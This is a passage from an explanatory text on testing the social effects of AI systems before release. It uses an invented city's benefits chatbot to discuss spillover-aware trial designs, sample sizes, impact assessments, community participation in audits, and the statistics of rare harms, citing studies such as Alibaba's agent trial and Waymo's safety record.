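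FRAME plans to recruit standing panels of thousands of people to work through realistic tasks online and report what they did with the system's answers, including when they ignored them, corrected them or gave up. Scripted chatbots will run the same tasks, and people and a language model will score the results. Comparing the two sets of conversations should show where people's behaviour changes the outcome. A second part of the project, the "metrics hub", will turn the findings into measures such as how much extra work a tool creates and whether some groups have to try harder to get the same result.

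Schwartz and Waters mention a benefits chatbot as one use. The invented city could sponsor a trial with a panel of people who have claimed benefits, which would cost less than building its own panel. The trial would provide evidence from many more people than a pilot at one office could, without giving FRAME access to real claims.

These trials would still lack some of what made the Nairobi and Thai trials informative. Panel members would know they were in a test, and their rent wouldn't depend on the claims they filled in. FRAME would reproduce an organisation's working conditions from a description, which could leave out something important, such as the lighting in Thailand, which nobody seems to have thought to describe. It would also rely on stand-in tasks for serious risks, and Schwartz and Waters acknowledge that a task nobody has checked against the real problem can become a "misleading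 shortcut". They also propose using panel data to build simulated users, which, like any other simulator, would need to be checked against people.

Sponsors will pay for the trials, which gives FRAME a reason to keep them happy. FRAME's rules let sponsors choose the questions but not the methods, the analysis or what gets published. An outsider could test whether FRAME follows these rules by checking whether it publishes results that embarrass a sponsor.

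No such results are available yet. The 2026 paper sets out plans and leaves the exact formulas for later, and Virginia State University's *FRAME* page lists no completed trials. For now, FRAME is a reasonable design for the stage between a controlled study and a supervised pilot. The city would still need to run the pilot in its own benefits office.

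## Measuring effects that reach beyond the users

Comparing people who have an AI system with people who don't can be badly misleading if one person's use affects other people. Suppose a fixed number of benefits officers decide every claim in the invented city. Forms prepared with the chatbot arrive complete, so officers tend to deal with them first. Residents who use the chatbot get a decision sooner, and everyone else waits longer.

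The invented figures below are based on the assumptions that everyone offered the chatbot uses it and that officers take as long to decide on its forms as on any others.

| Share of residents with the chatbot | Wait with it | Wait without it | Average wait | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30 days | 30 days | – |
| 25% | 18 days | 34 days | 30 days | 16 days |
| 50% | 20 days | 40 days | 30 days | 20 days |
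| 75% | 24 days | 48 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| 100% | 30 days | – | 30 days | – |

If half of residents had the chatbot, a controlled study would find that it saved 20 days. Ten of those days are a real gain for users. The other ten are a delay for everyone else, which the comparison counts as a benefit. Assigning residents at random doesn't prevent this error, because the chatbot affects the control group after assignment. The comparison would instead understate the benefit if complete forms saved officers time, because they would get to the other claims sooner too.

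Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. This includes spillover onto non-users, but users can also affect each other by competing for staff time. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, modelled programmes in which staff step in when someone needs help, such as Keheala, which supports tuberculosis patients in Kenya and contacts those who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. If a trial keeps enrolling patients without hiring more staff, patients eventually wait longer for help and the measured effect shrinks. Past a certain point, adding patients makes the trial less likely to detect a benefit.

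### Comparing whole communities

One remedy is to randomise whole towns, schools or workplaces, so that users and the people they affect are in the same group. If each benefits office had its own officers, the city could give the chatbot to randomly chosen offices and compare the average wait of all claimants in the two groups of offices, whether or not they used it. With the figures above, both groups would average 30 days, so the comparison would no longer show a false saving. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), a proposal for a school trial, describes randomising classrooms or schools as preferable because pupils might share the AI's help with classmates who don't have it.

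Randomising clusters of users instead of individuals can change a test's result. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes an online platform that tested one sharing strategy both ways at the same time. The strategy clearly increased the number of users who came back within a week when the platform randomised clusters, but the effect was hard to tell from noise when it randomised individuals.

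Randomising communities works only if effects stay inside their boundaries. If all 12 of the city's offices send their claims to one central team, chatbot claims from one office will delay claims from the others, and the comparison will be as misleading as before. The city would then have to count as a single community. To find the right boundary, testers can ask what people share or compete for, such as officers' time, appointments or jobs, and who else draws on it.

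Comparing whole communities shows the total effect but not who gains and who loses. A *randomised saturation design* can separate the gains from the losses. Researchers draw lots twice, first to set the share of each community that gets access and then to choose who gets it (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026, *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*). They can measure spillover by comparing people without access in communities with different shares. In the invented table, people without access wait 30, 34, 40 and 48 days as the share rises. The usual analysis assumes that spillover depends only on the share, not on which neighbours have access. Liu and colleagues also provide a test of whether anyone's spillover exceeds a limit set in advance, which would suit a city that could accept a delay of two days but not ten.

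Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, measured how job-placement help affected both the people offered it and those who weren't. In each of 235 French labour markets, they offered help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible young, educated job seekers. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gain was temporary and came partly at the expense of people who hadn't been offered help, particularly where the job market was weak, so the programme seems to have achieved very little overall.

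A Danish trial of about 92,000 people on unemployment benefit found a different kind of crowding. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022) varied the share of job seekers in each region who received tailored advice. Where fewer than half received it, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters did, the gain disappeared, apparently because people with similar profiles received similar advice and applied for the same jobs. Job seekers without the advice were no worse off. A pilot with few participants would therefore have shown a benefit that would disappear in a full release. Neither programme used a chatbot, but one that suggests the same vacancies or appointment times to many similar people could easily cause the same problem.

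A trial that introduces a system in random order, like the stepped-wedge trial of the city's offices, is often easier to arrange because every community eventually gets the system. This design assumes that offices already using the chatbot don't affect those still waiting, and that effects appear before the last offices start. With three offices joining each month, the city would have only three months to see those effects.

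### When randomising is impossible

If a company has already launched a system, or a government won't let researchers choose who gets it, researchers can compare how much a place with the system has changed with how much a similar place without it has changed. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both places would have changed by the same amount, or in the same proportion, if neither had the system.

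*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this method to study Google's AI Overviews, the written answers that appear above search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but only began doing so in the European Union in 2025. The researchers compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to their German versions.

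| Wikipedia edition | Average monthly visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Later visits as a share of earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 84.3% |
| German | 624 | 557 | 89.2% |

Dividing 84.3% by 89.2% gives 94.5%, so English visits fell by about 5.5% relative to German ones. Relative to the French edition, the fall was 4.8%. In a simple before-and-after comparison, AI Overviews would have appeared to cause a fall of nearly 16%.

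The English and German figures moved together before the launch, which supports the method's assumption. But the baseline is only five months long and doesn't cover the summer, so differences in readers' seasonal habits could explain part of the gap. On the other hand, only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger than the average effect.

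An experiment with more than 1,000 users supports the direction of the result. In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen found that AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by about 39.8% without making users more satisfied. A test that measured only user satisfaction would have missed the loss to websites.

### What to measure, and when to start

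The useful measures depend on which people or institutions the system could affect. The context brief is the best place to start, and simulated groups can suggest more candidates. The invented city might choose the following measures.

| Possible effect | Measure | Whom to include |
|---|---|---|
| Longer waits | Days from claim to decision, on average and for the slowest tenth | Every claimant, however they applied |
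| Less trust | Share who expect the city to treat a claim fairly | A random sample of residents, including those who have never claimed |
| A change in who seeks help | Share of eligible people who claim, by age and language | Eligible people who don't claim, as well as those who do |
| Local jobs | Paid hours of interpreters, telephone advisers and charity staff | Outside employers as well as the city |
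| Sameness | Similarity between appeal letters, in wording and in argument | Every appeal, with or without the chatbot |

To measure how alike the letters are, the team could compare every pair and average the similarity scores. It should score wording and content separately, because the two may not change together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that people's programming submissions became more alike in syntax after ChatGPT's release, with no comparable narrowing of ideas.

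Individuals can also benefit from AI while the group's work narrows. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a study in which scientists who used language models published more and were cited more, while scientists as a whole covered fewer topics. But AI doesn't always make people's choices more alike. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed a Washington Post experiment with 37,561 readers, some of whom saw an AI answer above their search results. As a group, the readers who saw the AI answer spread their attention more widely, but they also had more reading in common.

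The city has to collect a *baseline*, a record of how things stood before anyone had access. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises teams to plan this early, check what existing records cover, and prioritize the most important gaps. The city probably has years of data on waiting times but no record of the charity's hours or residents' trust, so it would have to start measuring those. A full year of baseline data would be best because claims vary by season. The city should also ask how many residents already use ChatGPT or similar products for help with claims. If many do, the trial will measure what the city's chatbot adds to those products, rather than the effect of introducing AI to a community that had none.

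### What recent studies have found

Few studies have measured these effects well. No published trial seems to have given an AI chatbot to randomly chosen towns and measured what happened to people who didn't use it. Some trials randomise schools or classes, but those that *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews measure pupils' own results in tests without AI. Reports of large commercial experiments may mention spillovers without measuring them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with up to 13 million people at an online retailer, and argues that spillovers were small because only a small share of the site's users were affected. That may be right for the experiments, but the retailer can't infer from it what will happen once everybody is affected.

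One of the clearest measurements comes from customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, while they dealt with all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all chats themselves.

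In Alibaba's trial, which randomised workers rather than chats, customers rated the standard chats 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale when workers had the AI agent. But those workers' other chats became 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.091 points higher, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. These other chats made up about 94% of the total, and ratings across all chats showed no clear change. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead, the same worker would have handled chats in both groups, and any extra attention would have improved the control chats. The trial lasted only 17 days, and customers rated only 17% of chats.

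Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, looked for spillovers at a hospital in Sichuan, China. They randomly chose 117 of 179 doctors, then offered a chatbot to half of the patients who had booked online with those doctors. The chatbot often warned about medicines but readily recommended tests. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a test.

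The other 62 doctors had no patients with the chatbot. If meeting chatbot users had changed how doctors treated everyone, patients without the chatbot would have fared differently between the two groups of doctors. Chen and colleagues found no such difference. However, only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, so only about one in twelve of the relevant visits to the 117 doctors involved a user. Doctors might still change their habits if half their patients arrived with a chatbot's advice. The design also couldn't detect a longer queue for tests, because both groups' patients would have waited in it.

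Market-wide effects are harder to measure. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com after the site gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with the tool sent letters that matched job adverts more closely. Across the site, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. People who wrote their own letters therefore lost a way to stand out, and newcomers with no work history may have lost most. The 52% figure compares the market before and after the tool arrived, so other changes may have contributed, though the fall was immediate. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses a model of the market to estimate that employers would hire the most able workers less often if letters carried no information.

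AI may also be adding to the work of American courts. In federal civil cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterwards, according to *The New Pro Se* (2026). *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) uses prisoners' cases as a comparison, presumably because few prisoners can use a chatbot. Among other cases, the share with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. From 2019 to 2025, the number of such cases rose by 62%, while the number in which everyone had a lawyer fell by 3%.

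A chatbot meant to persuade more people to claim benefits could cause long delays if it succeeds. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time officers are busy. If officers are busy 90% of the time, a 5.6% rise in claims makes them busy 95% of the time, and the wait more than doubles, from 9 units to 19. Everyone in the queue would wait longer, so comparing users with non-users would not reveal the delay.

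### How many communities a trial needs

Randomising communities takes more people than randomising individuals, as it did with the benefits offices in the field trial. Statisticians call the factor by which the sample must grow the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people measured in each community, and ρ is the correlation within a community, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all have the same result.

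The controlled study needed 2,316 eligible residents per group to detect a rise in wrongly abandoned claims from 1% to 2%. With 200 people per community and a correlation of 0.02 within communities, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98. The trial therefore needs about 11,500 people, or 58 communities, in each of its two groups, for a total of 116 communities and about 23,000 people.

| People measured per community | Design effect | People per group | Communities per group |
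|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 4,586 | 92 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 11,534 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 20.98 | 48,590 | 49 |

Measuring five times as many people in each community reduces the number of communities needed by only nine per group. Even with unlimited people in each community, the trial would need 47 communities per group, because the number can't fall below 2,316 × 0.02.

The answer also depends heavily on a correlation that the city would have to guess or estimate from old records. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical in its field. At 0.05, the city's trial would need 127 communities per group. The correlation could be much higher for waiting times, because everyone at an office is in the same queue. At 0.3, 200 claimants at one office provide about as much information as three claimants from separate offices.

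Adjusting for each community's baseline rate can reduce the number of communities needed. If the baseline rate has a correlation of 0.7 with the later rate, the adjustment cuts the number by about half, from 58 communities per group to 30. A trial also needs far fewer communities to detect a large effect on a common outcome. Detecting a fall in successful claims from 45% to 35% would take 373 people per group in a trial that randomizes individuals, or ten communities per group in one that randomizes communities, with the same design effect of 4.98.

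Developers can test for some community-level effects before release, but mostly large, common ones that appear quickly. A trial that opens a chatbot to everyone in 58 towns is already a substantial release. A national government or a company that serves many cities could still learn from such a trial by choosing at random which towns get the chatbot first. Anyone told that a product has passed a test of its effects on communities should ask how many communities took part and how large an effect the test could have missed.

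The invented city can't run such a trial with 12 offices. It can measure how many extra claims the chatbot brings in and how long officers spend on each one, then use a queueing model to predict how long everybody would wait. That prediction would be weaker evidence than a trial, because officers facing a longer queue might work faster, check claims less carefully or quit.

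## Assessing impact with the affected community

An *impact assessment* is a documented process for working out whom a system may affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. The invented city can use a queueing model to predict how long residents would wait, but the model can't determine whether that wait is acceptable, and the residents are better judges of that.

### The steps of an assessment

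The city first decides which version of the chatbot to assess, for which claims, and which decision the assessment should inform. It lists the groups the chatbot could affect, beginning with those in its context brief, and collects the evidence from earlier tests. For each harm, it estimates the likelihood and severity, chooses a way to prevent or repair the harm, and names the person responsible. It then publishes the result and says what will trigger a review, such as a new model or a change in the benefit rules.

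Part of the city's assessment might look like this, with invented figures.

| Who bears the harm | Likelihood | Severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible residents who wrongly abandon a claim | One extra case per 100 users | About £300 each | An adviser phones everyone who leaves without claiming |
| Residents who apply by phone and wait longer | Almost certain if officers deal with chatbot claims first | Ten more days without the money | Officers take claims in order of arrival |
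| Residents whose details the chatbot reveals | Six cases a month before repairs | Minor for most people, dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner | The chatbot can't open a record until staff confirm who is asking |

Organisations often rank risks by multiplying likelihood by severity. With 10,000 eligible users a year, the abandoned claims come to £30,000. If another 10,000 residents each wait ten days longer, the delays total 100,000 days. To compare the two, the city must decide how bad a day's wait is, which depends on who is waiting. Ten extra days may be a nuisance for someone with savings but put someone without them into rent arrears. The city's trials and records are the best source for likelihood, but the people who would bear a harm should have the main say in how severe it is.

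### Canada's scheme and the EU's

Canada has required impact assessments for automated decisions in its federal government since April 2019. Users include its veterans' department and the national police, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score puts a system in one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. For example, systems at Level II or above need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

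A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its system's risk score. A system with 90 of the 169 risk points (53%) would be at Level III, "high impact", but the deduction would reduce its score to 76.5 points (45%) and move it to Level II, "moderate impact". Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department can earn the 62 points it needs for the deduction from other measures alone.

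Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is strict for questions about mitigation, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm scores nothing. For questions about risk, a department can lower its score by knowing less about its system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also makes the senior official in charge of the programme responsible for the assessment, and that official may want the system launched.

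The EU's counterpart is the fundamental-rights impact assessment. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires one from public bodies and from companies that provide public services before they use most kinds of high-risk system. Organisations that use certain credit and insurance systems must also do one. The assessment must describe the people the system is likely to affect, the risks to them, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Under the EU's amended timetable, the duty starts on 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works.

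| | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | EU fundamental-rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do one | Federal departments whose systems make or support administrative decisions | Public bodies, companies providing public services, and some users of credit and insurance systems |
| When | At the start of design and again before launch | Before first use |
| Consulting affected people | Earns points | Encouraged in the Act's introduction, but not required by Article 27 |
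| Who sees it | Anyone, on a government website | The market surveillance authority, and rights bodies that need it for their work; public authorities also register a summary |
| Review | On a schedule, and when the system's functions or scope change | When the organisation using the system considers it out of date |
| Power to stop a system | None by itself; a higher level adds requirements | None by itself; the organisation notifies the authority of the results but doesn't need its approval |

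The city may not have to complete either assessment, since it isn't a federal body and its chatbot might not count as high-risk. It could still borrow from both by publishing its assessment in full and explaining how people can complain. The city would have to add its own power to stop the system, for instance through a council rule that the chatbot can't launch until every serious harm in the assessment has a measure to address it and a named person responsible for it.

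### From consultation to refusal

An organisation can complete either assessment without giving the affected people any say in the outcome. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described degrees of public participation as a ladder, drawing on conflicts over urban renewal in American cities. On the lowest rungs, officials stage participation to win people over. On the middle rungs, they inform people and ask for their views but keep the decision. At the top, people share the decision or make it. For the chatbot, the city could announce its plan, hold a public meeting, give claimants half the seats on a board that must approve the launch, or let a claimants' body veto it.

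*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers which found that most projects stop at consultation. It compares three American cases to explain why consultation so often changes little. Detroit police began using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract signed without public input. Civil rights groups opposed it at council hearings, but in 2020 the council voted to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, described herself as "beyond exhausted". A 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

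Oakland, California, has gone further. The council must approve surveillance technology before the city acquires it, and must first consider advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs. Elected councillors, rather than the commission, have the power to refuse, so Oakland is still short of the top rung. A right to review a system is also much less useful to people who lack the time or documents to do it. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to provide documents the commission had requested.

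### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone phones the county's child-welfare hotline to report suspected maltreatment, the tool scores the family's risk to help staff decide whether to investigate.

The county presents its process as a model of responsible practice. It sought bids from developers, commissioned an outside ethical review, and had evaluators study how it introduced the tool and what effect the tool had. In its published answers to common questions, the county calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six meetings about the project. At community meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already held. The ethical reviewers, Dare and Gambrill, argued that failing to use the most accurate measure available would itself raise serious ethical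 issues. That argument has force because staff have to judge every call somehow, and a bad judgement can leave a child in danger or put a blameless family through an investigation.

Pandey and Saxena read eight official documents about the tool and reached a different view. The outside participants named in the documents are service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families appear only as people whose data the tool uses. In a 2019 study, affected families had objected that such tools treat poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document recording that the county received, considered or rejected this objection when designing the tool.

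The eight documents include no minutes, so they are weak evidence of what people said in meetings. Families may have attended and raised the objection without anyone writing it down. At least one of the developers also knew of the objection, since Rhema Vaithianathan, first author of the county's report on building the model, co-wrote the 2019 study that involved families. But the study came out three years after the launch, and the county didn't have to reply to a developer's research paper.

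The two accounts address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The county's reviewers asked whether the tool was accurate and fair compared with the alternatives, while the families asked whether anyone should use poverty in this way at all. A 2022 analysis found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in how often Black and white children's cases went forward, and that staff reduced it to 9%. That is a good reason to keep staff in charge, but better results don't settle the families' question. The county may have had good reasons to reject their objection, but if so, it should have published them with the objection.

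### What communities have found

Communities can also examine systems without waiting for an invitation. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop that the group Queer in AI ran at a research conference. Sixteen queer participants worked in groups of four, and each group examined one of four kinds of system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot funded by personalised adverts, a filter for sexual images, and the labelling of hateful content by paid workers. They looked for harms in what the system produces, the behaviour it encourages, the contacts it creates or cuts off, and the terms people have to accept.

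Many of their concerns would not show up in a score for the model's answers. A chatbot could reply sympathetically to someone in debt, and what they disclosed could then be sold to a lender for advertising. Creators might censor themselves because they can't find out what the filter counts as "sexually explicit". Queer workers would spend their days reading hatred aimed at people like themselves. The group examining the therapy chatbot also recognised that it might do more good than harm for a young person with no safe access to a therapist.

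As Pranav and colleagues acknowledge, the workshop can't show that participants found more than a technical audit would have, because the organisers didn't run an audit for comparison. The participants had technical backgrounds, spent only 30 minutes on the analysis, and considered types of system rather than actual products. The worksheets may also have steered different groups towards similar answers.

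Teachers in Hawaii worked from real outputs. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oahu. The aim was to design tools for auditing AI rather than to complete an audit, but the educators also described faults they had seen. These fell into five groups:

- Errors, such as ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about Maui.
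- Shallow local detail, such as a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a fruit that many associate with the islands' colonisation.
- Western accounts of history that leave out Hawaiian ones.
- Pictures of classrooms in which every child looks Polynesian, although the islands' schools are very mixed.
- Pictures that make Hawaiian culture look like something from the past.

A test that checks each statement for accuracy would probably catch the confused stories and miss most of the other faults. In one example, ChatGPT described Captain Cook's welcome and death in Hawaii but left out the diseases his crew brought, and every sentence in such an answer could be true. Here too, the researchers made no comparison with a standard test. They also began each workshop with a presentation about bias in AI, which may have influenced what the educators noticed. The study involved only 22 people at two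 schools, so it can't show how common the faults are.

### When members of a community disagree

Most of the educators found the pineapple puzzle offensive, but some saw no bias in it. They also disagreed about who should control an auditing tool. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

Choosing one person to speak for a community hides disagreement within it. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues worked with blind and partially sighted people in the UK and with people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They treated participants as experts in their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who shared their identity. This is a sensible way to collect evidence, because one person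 can show that a harm is real without speaking for anyone else.

Assessing impact with the affected community doesn't settle who should decide. Suppose most of the city's claimants like the chatbot because they can use it at night, while those who can't read well fear losing the telephone line. As with the red team's annotators, a majority vote would override the people with the most to lose. The city could choose a panel of claimants by lot, with extra places for groups at higher risk, and let any of those groups require a published reply and a council vote before launch. The advice charity should have a say about its volunteers' workload, but it shouldn't speak for claimants, as service providers seem to have spoken for families in Allegheny.

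### Outcome data and access to the model

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that outside auditors usually need data on outcomes more than the access to the model that they often ask for. Such data shows what happened to the people whom a system scored, flagged or advised. Both work with Eticas, which audits AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing. But a case they cite from outside Eticas supports them well. A facial recognition system in Buenos Aires was legally limited to finding fugitives, but a court-ordered examination found that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, which no test of the model's accuracy could have revealed.

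Their own audit of a Latin American child-welfare system shows how outcomes can change the meaning of a good score. The system covered 3.9 million children and had a headline score of 0.94. This means that, given a random child whom the authorities later separated from their family and a random child whom they didn't, the model would rank the first as higher-risk 94% of the time. At the threshold staff used, however, the model detected only 73% of separated children.

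About three in 1,000 of the 3.9 million children, or roughly 11,700, were separated. At a detection rate of 73%, the model would flag about 8,500 of them and miss about 3,200. It suggested alerts for the top 5% of scores, or 195,000 children, so only about one alert in 23 would concern a child who was later separated. These figures are rough because the city-by-city rates may differ and the system sent alerts only in pilot areas, but a caseworker would learn more from them than from the 0.94.

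Developers had chosen to predict separation because it was the easiest outcome to predict, but it was a poor measure of mistreatment because many mistreated children never enter a separation programme. Migrant children were also likely to be missing from the records. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend using evidence from communities to fill such gaps.

Their audit also shows why access to information about the model and its training data still matters. Without it, they could not have discovered that the model scored 16- and 17-year-olds despite never having been trained on anyone that age. Auditors can use outcome data to detect a problem, but access helps them explain it. Before release, a system has no outcomes from real use, so auditors depend on controlled studies and field trials to produce outcome data.

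Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the organisations that commissioned it never published it, so outsiders cannot check whether they fixed the faults. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want organisations to agree by contract, before an audit begins, to publish the results. At that stage, nobody knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

### Keeping participation from becoming decoration

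Participation can be slow, and the people who take part may not represent the rest of the community. The workshops in Hawaii lasted only an hour each, but it had taken years to build the relationships with schools that they relied on. A team can save time later by turning what people say into repeatable tests. Johnson and colleagues did this with scoring guides that an AI model could apply to new images, although they found several limitations in the model's judgement. An unrepresentative group can still discover harms, as red teamers do, even if it can't show how common those harms are.

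It is harder to stop an organisation from holding meetings for show. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger", a record that links each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that anyone can run again after an update. The ledger also records who took part, on what terms and for what pay. Community stewards could receive the power to pause a particular function, and contributors could earn more if their tests continued to catch faults. The city's ledger might include these invented entries:

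| Contribution | Decision | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Somali speaker: "It asks for a birth certificate I could never get." | Accepted. The chatbot now lists other documents. | Ask the same question in all six languages after every update |
| Charity volunteer: "People bring us half-finished forms." | Partly accepted. The city pays for four extra hours a week. | Publish the charity's hours each month |
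| Claimants' group: "Don't put a chatbot between us and our rent." | Rejected, with reasons. The telephone line stays open, and the council votes again in six months. | Publish waiting times for telephone claims |

Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban planning projects, and no organisation seems to have tried the whole system in practice. Pandey and Saxena argue that organisations record comments that fit their forms and lose those that challenge the whole project. A ledger that lists only changes to the system would likewise leave out the claimants' group's objection, so it also needs to record refusals and demands not to build the system.

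A city could keep a complete ledger and still ignore its residents. Pandey and Saxena draw four conditions from the Oakland case for giving participation real force: a power to refuse that exists before the consultation starts, a reviewing body independent of the organisation, a duty on the organisation to justify the system, and an annual review. Three American cases can't establish that these conditions are enough, and Oakland's volunteers struggled even with them. The city could give its claimants' panel a paid staff member and a right to see the chatbot's records, and require the council to vote in public whenever it overrules the panel.

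## What no test before release can show

Even if the invented city runs every test described so far and gives its claimants' panel real power, some harms will appear only after release. Some are too rare to turn up in a test, and some happen only when many people depend on the system at once. Others develop slowly, or arise because people change their behaviour once the system exists. Organisations sometimes blame the limits of testing for a harm that somebody had warned them about.

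### Rare harms

Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, and that what happens in one conversation doesn't affect another. A single test conversation passes without the harm with probability 1 − p, and n of them all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error occurs in a small fraction p of cases, testers need about 3/p independent cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The city used the same rule to work out that, after 300 correct appeal deadlines, the error rate could still be 1%.

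| The harm occurs once in | Chance of seeing it in 5,000 test conversations | Test conversations needed for a 95% chance | Cases per day at 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | 99% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 39% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 3 million | 100 |

A developer who runs 5,000 test conversations will probably not see a harm that occurs once in 100,000. The same harm would occur about 1,000 times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

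Even the figure of 300,000 is optimistic, because it holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and reviewers recognise every case of harm. If they notice only half the cases, the developer needs 600,000.

Fixing the rare faults that testing finds may also achieve little. If a system had 1,000 different faults, each affecting one conversation in 10 million, a test of 300,000 conversations would reveal about 30 of them. If the developer fixed those 30, the other 970 would still cause about 9,700 failures a day on the same service, down from 10,000. Red teamers and hazard analysts can do better than this because they search where they expect faults, but that helps only with faults that somebody thinks to look for.

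### The mileage record of driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind was made in 2016 by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. Human drivers kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more than that, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

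Ten years later, one company, Alphabet's Waymo, has almost covered that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had on similar streets. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare its cars with human drivers on deaths alone. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough to show that its cars cause fewer.

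An outside study by IIHS, an institute funded by American car insurers, also showed a large benefit. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, however, that the study covered no freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty cars probably don't explain much of Waymo's own result, because crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

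A harder problem is that the cars keep changing. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that every software update, and every change in the cars' surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool data from different versions of a technology, and that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics. Both points are fair. At five million miles a week, one version would have to run unchanged for over a year to reach RAND's figure, and few companies would leave known faults unfixed for that long. The record is therefore good evidence about how Waymo has developed its cars on city streets, but weaker evidence about later software or other kinds of road.

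### Shared shocks

The formula for rare harms relies on failures being independent, but a power cut, a change in the law or a faulty update can make many copies of a system fail together.

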